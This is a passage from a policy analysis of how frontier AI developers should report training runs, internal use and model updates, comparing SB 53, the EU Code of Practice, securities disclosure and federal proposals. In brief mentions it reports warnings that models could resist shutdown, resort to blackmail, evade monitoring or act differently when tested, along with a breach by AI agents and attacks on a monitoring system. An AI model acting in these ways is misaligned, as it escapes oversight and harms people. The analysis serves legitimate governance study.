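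A statute that requires a report "before releasing a model" risks the same result, because a model is released only once, even if it later becomes more dangerous. To get closer to the rule in *Marsh*, the statute has to treat later updates or continued operation as further actions that require their own reports.

Merger law has a current dispute over the same question. In 2026 the Department of Justice and the FTC asked whether companies that restructure a deal during the review, for instance by offering to sell a division, should have to file again. ITIF opposed this, arguing that the agencies already knew about the deal and could get further details through a Second Request or a timing agreement. The argument is reasonable for mergers, because an agency with an open investigation can delay a deal the company wants to close. It would not apply to a frontier model under SB 53, because California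 has no waiting period to extend.

The EPA's significant new use rules for chemicals fit AI somewhat better. A chemical's structure stays the same, but people find new uses for it, so the EPA can require anyone planning a use named in a rule to file a new notice at least 90 days ahead. The weakness for AI is that an official has to foresee the use and name it.

### Why the assumptions fail for AI

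Release comes late in the life of a frontier model. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and the models they use internally to be usually more capable than any the public can use. Developers may also run them with fewer safeguards. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's researchers had turned off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity to measure what the models could do. One of the two models involved was unreleased, and the agents harmed an outside company before OpenAI had finished its internal testing. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

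In such cases, the developer alone decides whether to use the model itself, but it bears only part of the resulting risk. If it reported at release, the public would learn about a danger that had existed for months.

A model can also change after release. The developer can run more reinforcement learning on it and put the new weights behind the same product name, so customers can unknowingly use a different model from the one described in the transparency report. The developer can also make the model more capable without changing its weights. For example, it can give the model tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It can also increase inference compute, the computation the model uses while answering, by letting it work longer on a problem or make many attempts and keep the best. A test at release measures the model with the tools and compute budget it had in the test,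 so the published result may be out of date if either grows.

When Anthropic registered its shares in October 2026, it warned that emergent capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", in a passage quoted by The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). It added that it might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model at significant expense.

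Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* raises a related objection to state laws on algorithmic discrimination, which require a business to write an impact assessment before it uses an AI system. The essay accepts that this could make sense for a bank building a model that only predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. But a dentist who tries out a general-purpose model learns what it is good for by using it, and these laws would require the dentist to describe the intended uses beforehand. The essay concludes that such laws should exempt general-purpose models. The objection has less force against laws on catastrophic risk, because a developer can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen without knowing how any particular customer will use it, though the developer cannot assume the result will stay the same after the next update.

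### One model over a year

Suppose a large developer starts training a model on 1 January, begins using it internally on 1 May and releases it on 1 September. On 15 October, further reinforcement learning makes the model much better at finding security flaws in software. On 10 November, the developer gives the model a web browser and lets it work on a task for hours instead of minutes, without changing the weights. On 5 December, it fine-tunes the model to stop refusing harmless medical questions.

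| Date | Event | Report triggered by release | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Training starts | None | 31 March |
| 1 May | Internal use starts | None | 30 June |
| 1 September | Release | 1 September | 30 September |
| 15 October | More reinforcement learning | Only if the model counts as "substantially modified" | 31 December |
| 10 November | New tool and more inference compute | Doubtful | 31 December |
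| 5 December | Small fine-tuning run | Probably none | 31 December |

A duty triggered by release leaves the first eight months unreported, including all four months of purely internal use. If the law covers training and internal use as well as released models, and the developer files on the last day of each quarter, a quarterly duty leaves no event unreported for more than three months. American public companies get 40 or 45 days after a quarter ends to file, and allowing AI developers the same time would extend the longest gap to about four and a half months.

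The existing regimes would treat the updates differently. California and New York would probably require a new transparency report for the October update, since it added a dangerous skill. It is less clear whether they would require one for the November update, because adding a browser and a longer time limit arguably changes the product around the model rather than the model itself. Neither state would be likely to learn of the December update. Illinois also requires a transparency report. Under its law and California's, a summary of an internal-use assessment could reveal an update if the developer had assessed it while using it internally.

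The EU's Code of Practice handles the later part of the year best. A signatory files a report on each model with the AI Office and must update it if it has reason to think a change has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, additional tools and increased inference compute, so it could cover both October and November. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. Signatories must also generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. However, users may see only a summary of these reports.

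### Where to draw the line around "substantially modified"

SB 53 counts the compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. However, it does not define "substantially modified", so it is unclear when a changed model needs a new report.

A drafter could draw the line by compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Auditors can check such a number fairly easily. But a small, well-aimed training run can add a dangerous skill, and a large one can add very little. The November update in the example also involved no training.

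Measured capability is closer to what matters. The developer would repeat its tests for dangerous abilities after each update and report if a score rose by more than a set margin. This brings back the problem of developers who test badly or not at all. The tests may also mislead an honest developer, since a model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in a draft of its prospectus, quoted in Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

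Any margin also lets a developer avoid reporting by making a series of small updates. If the margin is 10 points on some test, six updates of 4 points each will raise the score by 24 points without triggering a report. The remedy is to compare each new version with the last reported version, rather than with the one before it. The third update would then require a report, because the score would have risen by 12 points in total.

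A third option is a list of changes that always require a new disclosure, such as access to the internet, a large increase in inference compute or the removal of a safeguard. Developers would find a list easy to follow, but it would need regular revision and would cover some trivial changes. The best statutory test probably combines a list with a cumulative capability margin. The exact threshold matters less if the developer has to file quarterly anyway, because an update that falls below it would go unreported for three months at most.

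### Reports that continue after the sale

Securities law supplements the one-off registration statement with continuing disclosure. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies with publicly traded shares to keep reporting for as long as they remain listed. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) describes the three main forms: the annual Form 10-K, the quarterly Form 10-Q, and Form 8-K, which announces a significant event, generally within four business days. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require an 8-K, while others require one only if the company judges them material. To decide whether a possible future event is material, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude. A 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, which would alarm investors in a small company but hardly matter to those in a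 very large one.

Strauss and colleagues want to extend this system to AI, following the SEC's 2023 rule for cyber incidents. They would add an item to Form 8-K for material AI incidents and a standing section to Form 10-K on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, which outside suppliers it depends on and what it does when something goes wrong. The SEC would first issue guidance on which AI events are material. Companies would tag the main facts in machine-readable form so that analysts could compare companies.

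Strauss and colleagues also looked at what companies already report. Between November 2022 and September 2025, 1,741 companies filed 7,856 Form 8-Ks that concerned AI. They used a small language model to classify the tone of the filings with enough text, and it rated about two-thirds of those as positive. The classification is rough, but the subjects of the filings also suggest that companies mostly used the form to announce good news. Most filings dealt with business matters such as licensing deals and cloud contracts, and safety rarely came up.

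The proposal's weak point for frontier AI is its trigger. Strauss and colleagues say a change to a model should not require a filing unless it has a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance or financial results. Their examples include a model that misprices loans and an outage that interrupts a service. They would also count important changes to safety guardrails, which is closer to the concerns of SB 53. But if a model evades its developer's monitoring for a week, does no damage and is caught, the incident might never become material to investors, although a safety regulator would badly want to know.

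METR wants periodic reports partly to avoid a rush before each launch, and its reasoning starts from the risk to the public. METR (2025) announced that it would periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole. This makes sense because a company's monitoring, security and staff habits affect every model it runs. A single assessment can also cover several versions, which saves work when updates come every few weeks.

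METR put the plan into practice in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The exercise shows that developers can disclose a good deal about models before releasing them. However, participation was voluntary, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could publish. A statute would be needed to include unwilling developers.

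The federal blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026 would write the quarterly and event-driven pattern into law. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter on how far AI has automated their own research, and file again within four business days of a material change. The reports would rest on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a human reviewed. Developers could add their own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' time that AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also have to report whether human supervisors had enough time and information to review the work properly. ARI singles out automated research because it could speed up every other danger and advance faster than regulators can revise their standards.

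In the worked example, ARI's quarterly report would disclose the October update if the update let the model take over more of the company's research. The report would not have to mention a new ability to help with biological weapons, which the blueprint leaves to published risk reports, system cards and government examiners. The blueprint's text starts the four-day deadline when the developer discovers the change, but its summary table starts it when the change happens. Automation tends to increase gradually, so the two dates could be far apart. If the deadline runs from discovery, developers have an incentive not to look for changes, unless the law also covers changes they should have noticed.

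### What Anthropic's share registration revealed

Anthropic's IPO tested securities disclosure in the autumn of 2026. The company had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June, which gave it the option of selling shares once the SEC finished its review. A company may keep such a draft private until 15 days before it starts pitching to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists an amended version on 2 November, a price range on 10 November and the first trades on 19 November.

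Anthropic's October filing ran to 335 pages, 93 of them on risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 pages of risks in the filing of SpaceX, a rival AI developer that listed in June. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that its models could resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". It also acknowledged that progress might outpace its ability to evaluate new models.

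The filing was more specific about money and control. The founders hold a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the vote, and a trust meant to protect the company's mission elects four of the seven directors. As of the November amendment, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. These facts matter for safety because they show who could overrule a commercial decision and how much revenue the company will need to pay its bills. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

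A reader of an S-1 would learn much less about any particular model. Jia notes that SEC rules do not specifically address modern AI risks. They require a company to discuss whatever makes the investment risky. Form S-1 has no item for the start of a training run, the results of a test for dangerous abilities or the failure of a safeguard. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic admits it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, but the form does not require it to say which calls were close.

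Commentators disagreed about how candid the filing was. CBS News emphasized the extraordinary dangers it described, while thezvi thought it played the danger down and treated alignment, getting models to do what their developers intend, as an ordinary technical matter. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it barely covered risks to people other than investors and called for a second kind of prospectus. Jia, writing before the filing, was more hopeful. She thought existing rules already compel much of what AI companies should disclose, and that the SEC could use its comments on filings to develop materiality standards for the industry.

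Chakravorti's complaint is hard to address through securities law, which judges materiality by what matters to investors. SB 53 counts damage of more than $1 billion in a single incident as a catastrophe, but that was less than a tenth of 1 percent of the value of Anthropic's outstanding shares, about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. Investors would still care about such an accident, since lawsuits, new laws and lost customers might follow and cost Anthropic money. But they would lose no money from harm that didn't affect the company's finances.

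Securities law has one advantage over a safety report full of vague assurances, in that it gives a listed developer good reason to mention known incidents alongside its warnings. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), a federal appeals court held that a company may mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already come about. Anthropic described an incident from September 2025 in which, it said, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets.

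Anthropic now has to file continuing reports under the 1934 Act, but OpenAI does not. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had since signalled that it would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest likely date for the listing.

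Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on the JOBS Act of 2012. Companies previously had to register once they had 500 shareholders of record. The act raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or otherwise qualified as "accredited" investors, and excluded employees paid in stock from the count. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the investors behind such vehicles individually, and require a company to register after raising, for instance, $1 billion privately. An AI safety law can avoid the problem more simply by covering developers based on training compute, as the states already do, whether or not the public can buy their shares.

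### The costs of continuing reports

Continuing disclosure costs more, and officials can easily ask for too much. In February 2025 the merger agencies introduced a new notification form that, by the FTC's estimate, took about three times as long to complete as the old one. ITIF puts the added burden at $139.3 million a year. A federal court struck down the new form a year later, and the old one came back into use. ITIF complains that the agencies never showed that the extra questions about suppliers led them to investigate more deals. An AI regulator could avoid the same complaint by recording how often each item in a quarterly report led it to ask a question, open an inquiry or change a rule, and dropping the items that never did.

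Repeated reporting also leads to boilerplate. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis finding that 56 percent of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, and a separate academic study finding that companies such as Netflix and Salesforce discussed it only superficially. SEC staff repeatedly wrote to companies asking for details. A frontier developer could easily file the same report every quarter and change only the dates. The auditable figures that ARI insists on would help, as would requiring each report to begin with what has changed since the last one.

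Another drawback of fixed dates is that companies plan around them. Strauss and colleagues worry that listed companies arrange decisions to suit the financial calendar. A developer could likewise time a risky internal deployment for the day after a quarter closes. Reports of material changes are meant to cover the time between fixed dates, but they depend on the developer's own judgment of what is material.

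### What a release trigger still does better

Anyone can see that a company has released a model, check for the transparency report and complain if it is missing. But when a developer leaves an internal model out of a confidential quarterly report, only an insider or an examiner is likely to notice.

A report published at launch also reaches outsiders when they can use it. A hospital deciding whether to buy access to a model wants information about that model, which may not appear in the developer's overall risk assessment from the previous quarter. Security researchers can start checking the company's claims as soon as they can use the product. If the law requires the report before launch, a developer eager to launch also has a strong incentive to finish it.

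A drafter can keep these advantages while also requiring disclosure before release. The developer would report each quarter on its most capable models, wherever it was using them, and promptly report any material change between quarterly reports. At release, it would publish a shorter document that drew on the latest quarterly assessment and explained any differences. The statute could also require a developer to report any model clearly more capable than its released ones within, for example, 30 days of first using it internally. In the worked example, the government would then learn about the model by 31 May, three months before the public could use it.

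## Deciding who must report, and what they report about training runs

Legislators have mostly used three measurements to decide which companies must report: the compute used to train a model, the developer's revenue, and its spending on AI.

### Thresholds on compute, revenue and spending

The EU and the American states both start from training compute, with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", its term for dangers large enough to affect the whole European market, and gives the developer the heaviest duties. Neither threshold is a point at which models are known to become dangerous. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that no research finding singles out 10^26. Supporters of SB 1047, the bill that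 Governor Newsom vetoed, chose the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 and Claude 3.

California uses revenue to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties. As Kodama and Chen explain, a "large" developer must have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, as well as a model above the compute threshold. Revenue is easy to check and shows roughly whether a company can afford compliance staff, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would stay in the lighter tier however capable its models became, so it would not have to publish a framework or send the state any summary of its internal-use assessments.

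The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds a test based on spending. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the bill was with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsors are still revising it. The July text has three tiers.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
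| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also a framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration and quarterly internal-use summaries |
| Very large frontier developer | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The bill measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, includes affiliated companies, and recalculates every month. Under California's law, by contrast, a company that grows quickly in February stays in the lighter tier until the next calendar year. The bill also counts spending regardless of how the company accounts for it, so a developer could not lower its total by recording a purchase as a long-term asset.

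The upper tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and earned $40 million would still be in the lowest tier.

Measuring the revenue of a single system leaves a larger gap, because an unreleased model has earned nothing. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would cover a system only if training it cost over $100 million in computing and an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a structured test, which the bill's definition of an incident also excludes.

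### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier AI statute should apply to certain kinds of companies, such as those with large research budgets, rather than to certain kinds of models. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

Their main complaint about training compute is that it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering and did better the longer it reasoned. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects. A developer can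 also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and a law based on each model's training compute would miss all of them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think total training compute will become harder to define. Developers train models on text generated by other models, and a statute has to specify whether the compute used to generate that text counts. Training runs crash and restart from a saved copy, so some of the computation is repeated. A model above the threshold might discover a more efficient design that the developer uses to train a successor below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another. Developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit training records to catch them.

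Some dangers do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal an important training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together. They compare AI developers to banks, which American law largely regulates as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs, by contrast, go through approval one at a time, and a manufacturer's later actions do not usually make a pill that has already shipped more dangerous.

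Applying the law to companies rather than individual models would also avoid the dispute over when a modified model counts as new. Each developer would report periodically on whether any of its systems had gained dangerous abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one under the spending limit. They answer that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. The second is that dangerous abilities might spread to cheap models from small companies, which a spending test would miss. They admit they have no very good answer to this. The California Legislature also acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies, or models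 behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The best argument for using compute is that a developer can calculate it before a run begins. The developer has to reserve the chips months ahead, and it knows roughly how large the model will be and how much data it will use. The recitals of the AI Act, which explain the law's purpose, give this as the reason developers can tell in advance whether they will pass the threshold. A company also sets its research budget in advance, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample covers planned spending. But measuring spending takes more judgment than measuring compute, which depends on physical machines that an inspector can count. A company such as Google would have to decide how much of the cost of a shared data center, or of an engineer who also works on search, to count as AI development. A spending test also cannot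 identify which run a company should report.

Four hypothetical companies show how much the choice matters. The first three have each trained a model with 1.08 × 10^26 operations. The fourth, the efficient developer, used 4.8 × 10^25 for its largest model. None of the four plans a sharp change in spending. The table gives dollar figures for the last year and then for the last three years. It also includes the test from ARI's federal blueprint, which requires a model trained with at least 10^26 operations and at least $100 million spent on training AI models in the past year. The first three companies all meet that spending condition.

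| Company | Revenue | AI spending | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | ARI | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product | $10 million; $20 million | $1.5 billion; $3 billion | Lighter tier | Lowest tier | Covered | Covered |
| Growing start-up | $200 million; $300 million | $900 million; $2 billion | Lighter tier | Middle tier | Covered | Not covered |
| Software company with one large model | $20 billion; $55 billion | $300 million; $600 million | Heavier tier | Lowest tier | Covered | Not covered |
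| Efficient developer | $3 billion; $6 billion | $5 billion; $12 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The efficient developer is the most worrying case because it spends more than the other three combined, yet no test that requires 10^26 operations covers it. A drafter can fix this by joining the tests with "or", so that the law covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI. The spending test is limited to general-purpose AI because a car maker might spend as much on driving software.

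Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, as a sensible intermediate step, a statute that uses a compute threshold to select companies and then regulates the whole company. SB 53 already does much of this, because the frameworks it requires must cover matters such as governance and the security of model weights.

### Calculating whether a model crosses the threshold

For most large language models, this formula gives a good estimate of the compute used in pre-training:

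compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many current models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula counts only the parameters used to process a given token, called active parameters.

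Suppose a developer plans a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations

The result is nearly five times the EU's threshold and just under half of California's. The developer then uses another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. If those operations count, the total is 1.08 × 10^26, and California's law applies.

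In this example, reinforcement learning accounts for about 56 percent of the compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates in 2025 that all training after pre-training took 10 to 20 percent of the total, though many observers expected the share to rise. If the share here were 20 percent, the total would be 6 × 10^25, and California's law would not cover the model.

The result can also depend on what counts as reinforcement learning. The model generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from them, which takes about six. If it learns from every attempt once, generation uses a quarter of the compute. A developer that left out this quarter would report 4.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning and 9.3 × 10^25 in total, which is below California's threshold. SB 53 includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, so generating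 the attempts probably counts, but a statute could settle this in a sentence.

### How each law counts later training

The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), confirms that SB 53 counts later training. The model in the example therefore crosses the threshold. The result should be the same in New York and Illinois, which largely share California's definitions.

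California's definition of a frontier developer also covers a company that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute. The law therefore applies from the first day of pre-training if the developer had already planned the reinforcement learning, and otherwise from when it decided to add it. Only compute that the company itself uses counts, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model does not become a frontier developer.

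The FRONTIER Act also adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total, but its wording has two weaknesses. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and, unlike California's law, does not mention intended compute. A company halfway through a large run could argue that it has not yet trained a frontier model. The bill also counts any "other substantial modification", but defines that phrase as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. Releasing weights uses no training compute, so the definition is little help in calculating a total.

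The EU's recitals count all computation meant to improve a model's abilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data written by a model). California's definition does not mention synthetic data. If the developer in the example had used another 2 × 10^25 operations to write training text, a European regulator would count them, but it is unclear whether they would count in California. ARI's blueprint includes planned compute, since it covers models "undergoing training intended to use" 10^26 operations, but it does not specify how to count later training.

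| Rule | Later reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Compute planned but not yet used |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Counts | Unclear | Counts |
| FRONTIER Act | Counts | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Counts before deployment | Counts | Counts once the developer knows it will pass the threshold |
| ARI blueprint | Unclear | Unclear | Counts |

### Keeping the threshold up to date

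A fixed compute threshold can come to cover too many models or too few. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and the law may come to cover models well behind the frontier. But better training methods can also let a developer build a model with dangerous abilities using less compute than the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the aim is to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The bill tells the official to consider algorithmic efficiency, even though that would often be a reason to lower the compute threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold in either direction. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes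 to the legislature, once a year from 2027. ARI wants a regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

Although a capability threshold seems closer to the law's purpose, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring the company under the law. They also note that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training. A law can still use a compute threshold to determine which developers must test their models, then use the test results to determine which of them must do more.

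### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a federal duty to report training runs. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The duty applied to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies developing or intending to develop such a model had to report their training activities, how they protected those activities from theft and sabotage, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

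The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to file every quarter if they planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is the capacity of about 100,000 high-end chips. The department would then have sent each company questions about the run, security and testing, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

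President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The department had not yet finalized the rule, so the quarterly duty never took effect.

Under the proposal, officials could have learned about a training run months before it began. No state law gives them such advance notice now, and the FRONTIER Act would not either. The order was also short-lived, which shows the weakness of creating such a duty without Congress. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but the reporting program depended on a president who wanted to use the Act that way.

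### What developers must report now

The EU comes closest to requiring notice of a training run. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will meet it. A company planning the 4.8 × 10^25 run in the example would know this in advance, so the two weeks could begin before training starts. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer can also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. It does not need permission to continue training.

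The duty to notify falls on developers that place models on the European market, so a company that kept a model for its own use in California could argue that the duty did not apply. The definition of a general-purpose model that Kodama and Chen quote also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with a notice that may be due before training has finished.

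The AI Act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation on each general-purpose model, including its architecture and number of parameters, how it was trained, where the data came from, the compute and time used, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation methods and results. A training-run report would need these facts, but developers give them to the AI Office or a national authority only on request, so the office has to know enough about a model to ask.

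California does not require developers to give notice of a training run. Their quarterly summaries of internal use might mention training if, for example, a developer uses an early version of a model to write code for that model's later training. But a summary does not have to give the model's name, its compute or the date internal use began. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar duty in New York's act to file confidential quarterly summaries. The paper also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires model reports to describe how the developer has used a model to build, oversee or evaluate other models.

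The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summary requirement is slightly stronger than California's. It requires a summary of "an assessment", where California's requires one of "any assessment", and this wording seems to imply that the developer has made one. The developer would also need the Under Secretary's agreement to follow any schedule other than the quarterly one.

Registries collect simpler information. The FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current statement on file with the Commerce Department, with a penalty of $10,000 for each day without one. The statement would list the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. Private companies would have to name everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent, and listed companies only those with at least 50 percent. The department would publish a list of registered developers.

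This registry would help an official find the right person to call after an incident, but it would not list any models or training runs. The AI Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A training-run registry could also give each run a number, which the developer would use in every later report on the resulting model. Officials could then connect an incident in November to a run that started in January, even if the developer had renamed the model in between.

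### What a training-run report could contain

A legislator who wants earlier notice has to decide which facts are worth the risk of collecting them.

| Field | What a regulator learns | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | When to expect a new model and when to ask for test results | The company's product schedule |
| Planned compute | Whether the law applies, and roughly how large an advance to expect | Research strategy and budget |
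| Hardware location | Where to inspect, and which country's laws apply | A target for spies and saboteurs |
| Security | How hard it would be to steal the weights | Weak points an attacker could use |
| Evaluation results | Which dangerous abilities have appeared before release | How far ahead of its rivals the company is |
| Share of research done by AI | Whether development may be speeding up, and how much people still check | Research methods, and a reason for rivals to hurry |

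Planned compute is more useful together with a description of the hardware, because an official can check one against the other:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

Suppose a developer reports a run of 1.08 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that speed, which is plausible for a large run, together they perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second. The run should take 5.4 million seconds, or about 62 days. If the same chips are still working on it after four months, either the run has gone badly or the developer has used about twice the compute it reported. Reinforcement learning often achieves a lower share of peak speed, so a mismatch would justify questioning the developer but would not prove the report false.

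Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors would value early knowledge of a new pre-training run. They suggest that developers first tell regulators and auditors how an internal model relates to the company's released models, then publish this after a short delay. Developers could disclose a run's start date the same way. The public version could give compute as a range, such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 operations, while the regulator received the estimate itself.

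Security information is the most dangerous to collect in detail. Charnock and colleagues separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Publishing the principles a company trains its model to follow will rarely help an attacker, but describing its monitoring software might. Charnock and colleagues would send such details only to trusted outsiders, over secure channels. A training-run report may only need to state who last tested the defenses, when, and whether the company has fixed the problems they found. Outside tests can uncover new vulnerabilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR found several after spending three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents.

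The timing of evaluations matters because a half-trained model may fail a test it would pass a month later, so a single result from the middle of a run could be falsely reassuring. A law could instead require developers to report results after pre-training and again after reinforcement learning. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report their internal models' scores on a few public tests after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They name RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software development. But they acknowledge that the best models may soon score too high for these tests to distinguish between them, so a statute should leave the choice of test to an agency.

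The share of research done by AI is the hardest field to define. A company might count lines of code, hours saved or compute, and get very different answers. Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold increase in productivity from using Mythos Preview, but that figure does not measure how much work the model did without supervision. The auditable figures in ARI's quarterly reports would suit this field better. A high share of autonomous work is more worrying if few people check the results, so the report also needs the figure for human review.

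### What to ask about models in internal use

Charnock and colleagues provide the most detailed list of questions about a developer's internal use of its own models. They focus on models that perform "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's main computing systems. Unlike most earlier writers, they include models that the public can also use. This seems right, because a model that helps train its successor can do just as much damage inside the company whether or not the public can use it. The definition also excludes internal models that do no privileged tasks, such as a chatbot that only answers questions about holiday pay.

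Their questions fall into four categories.

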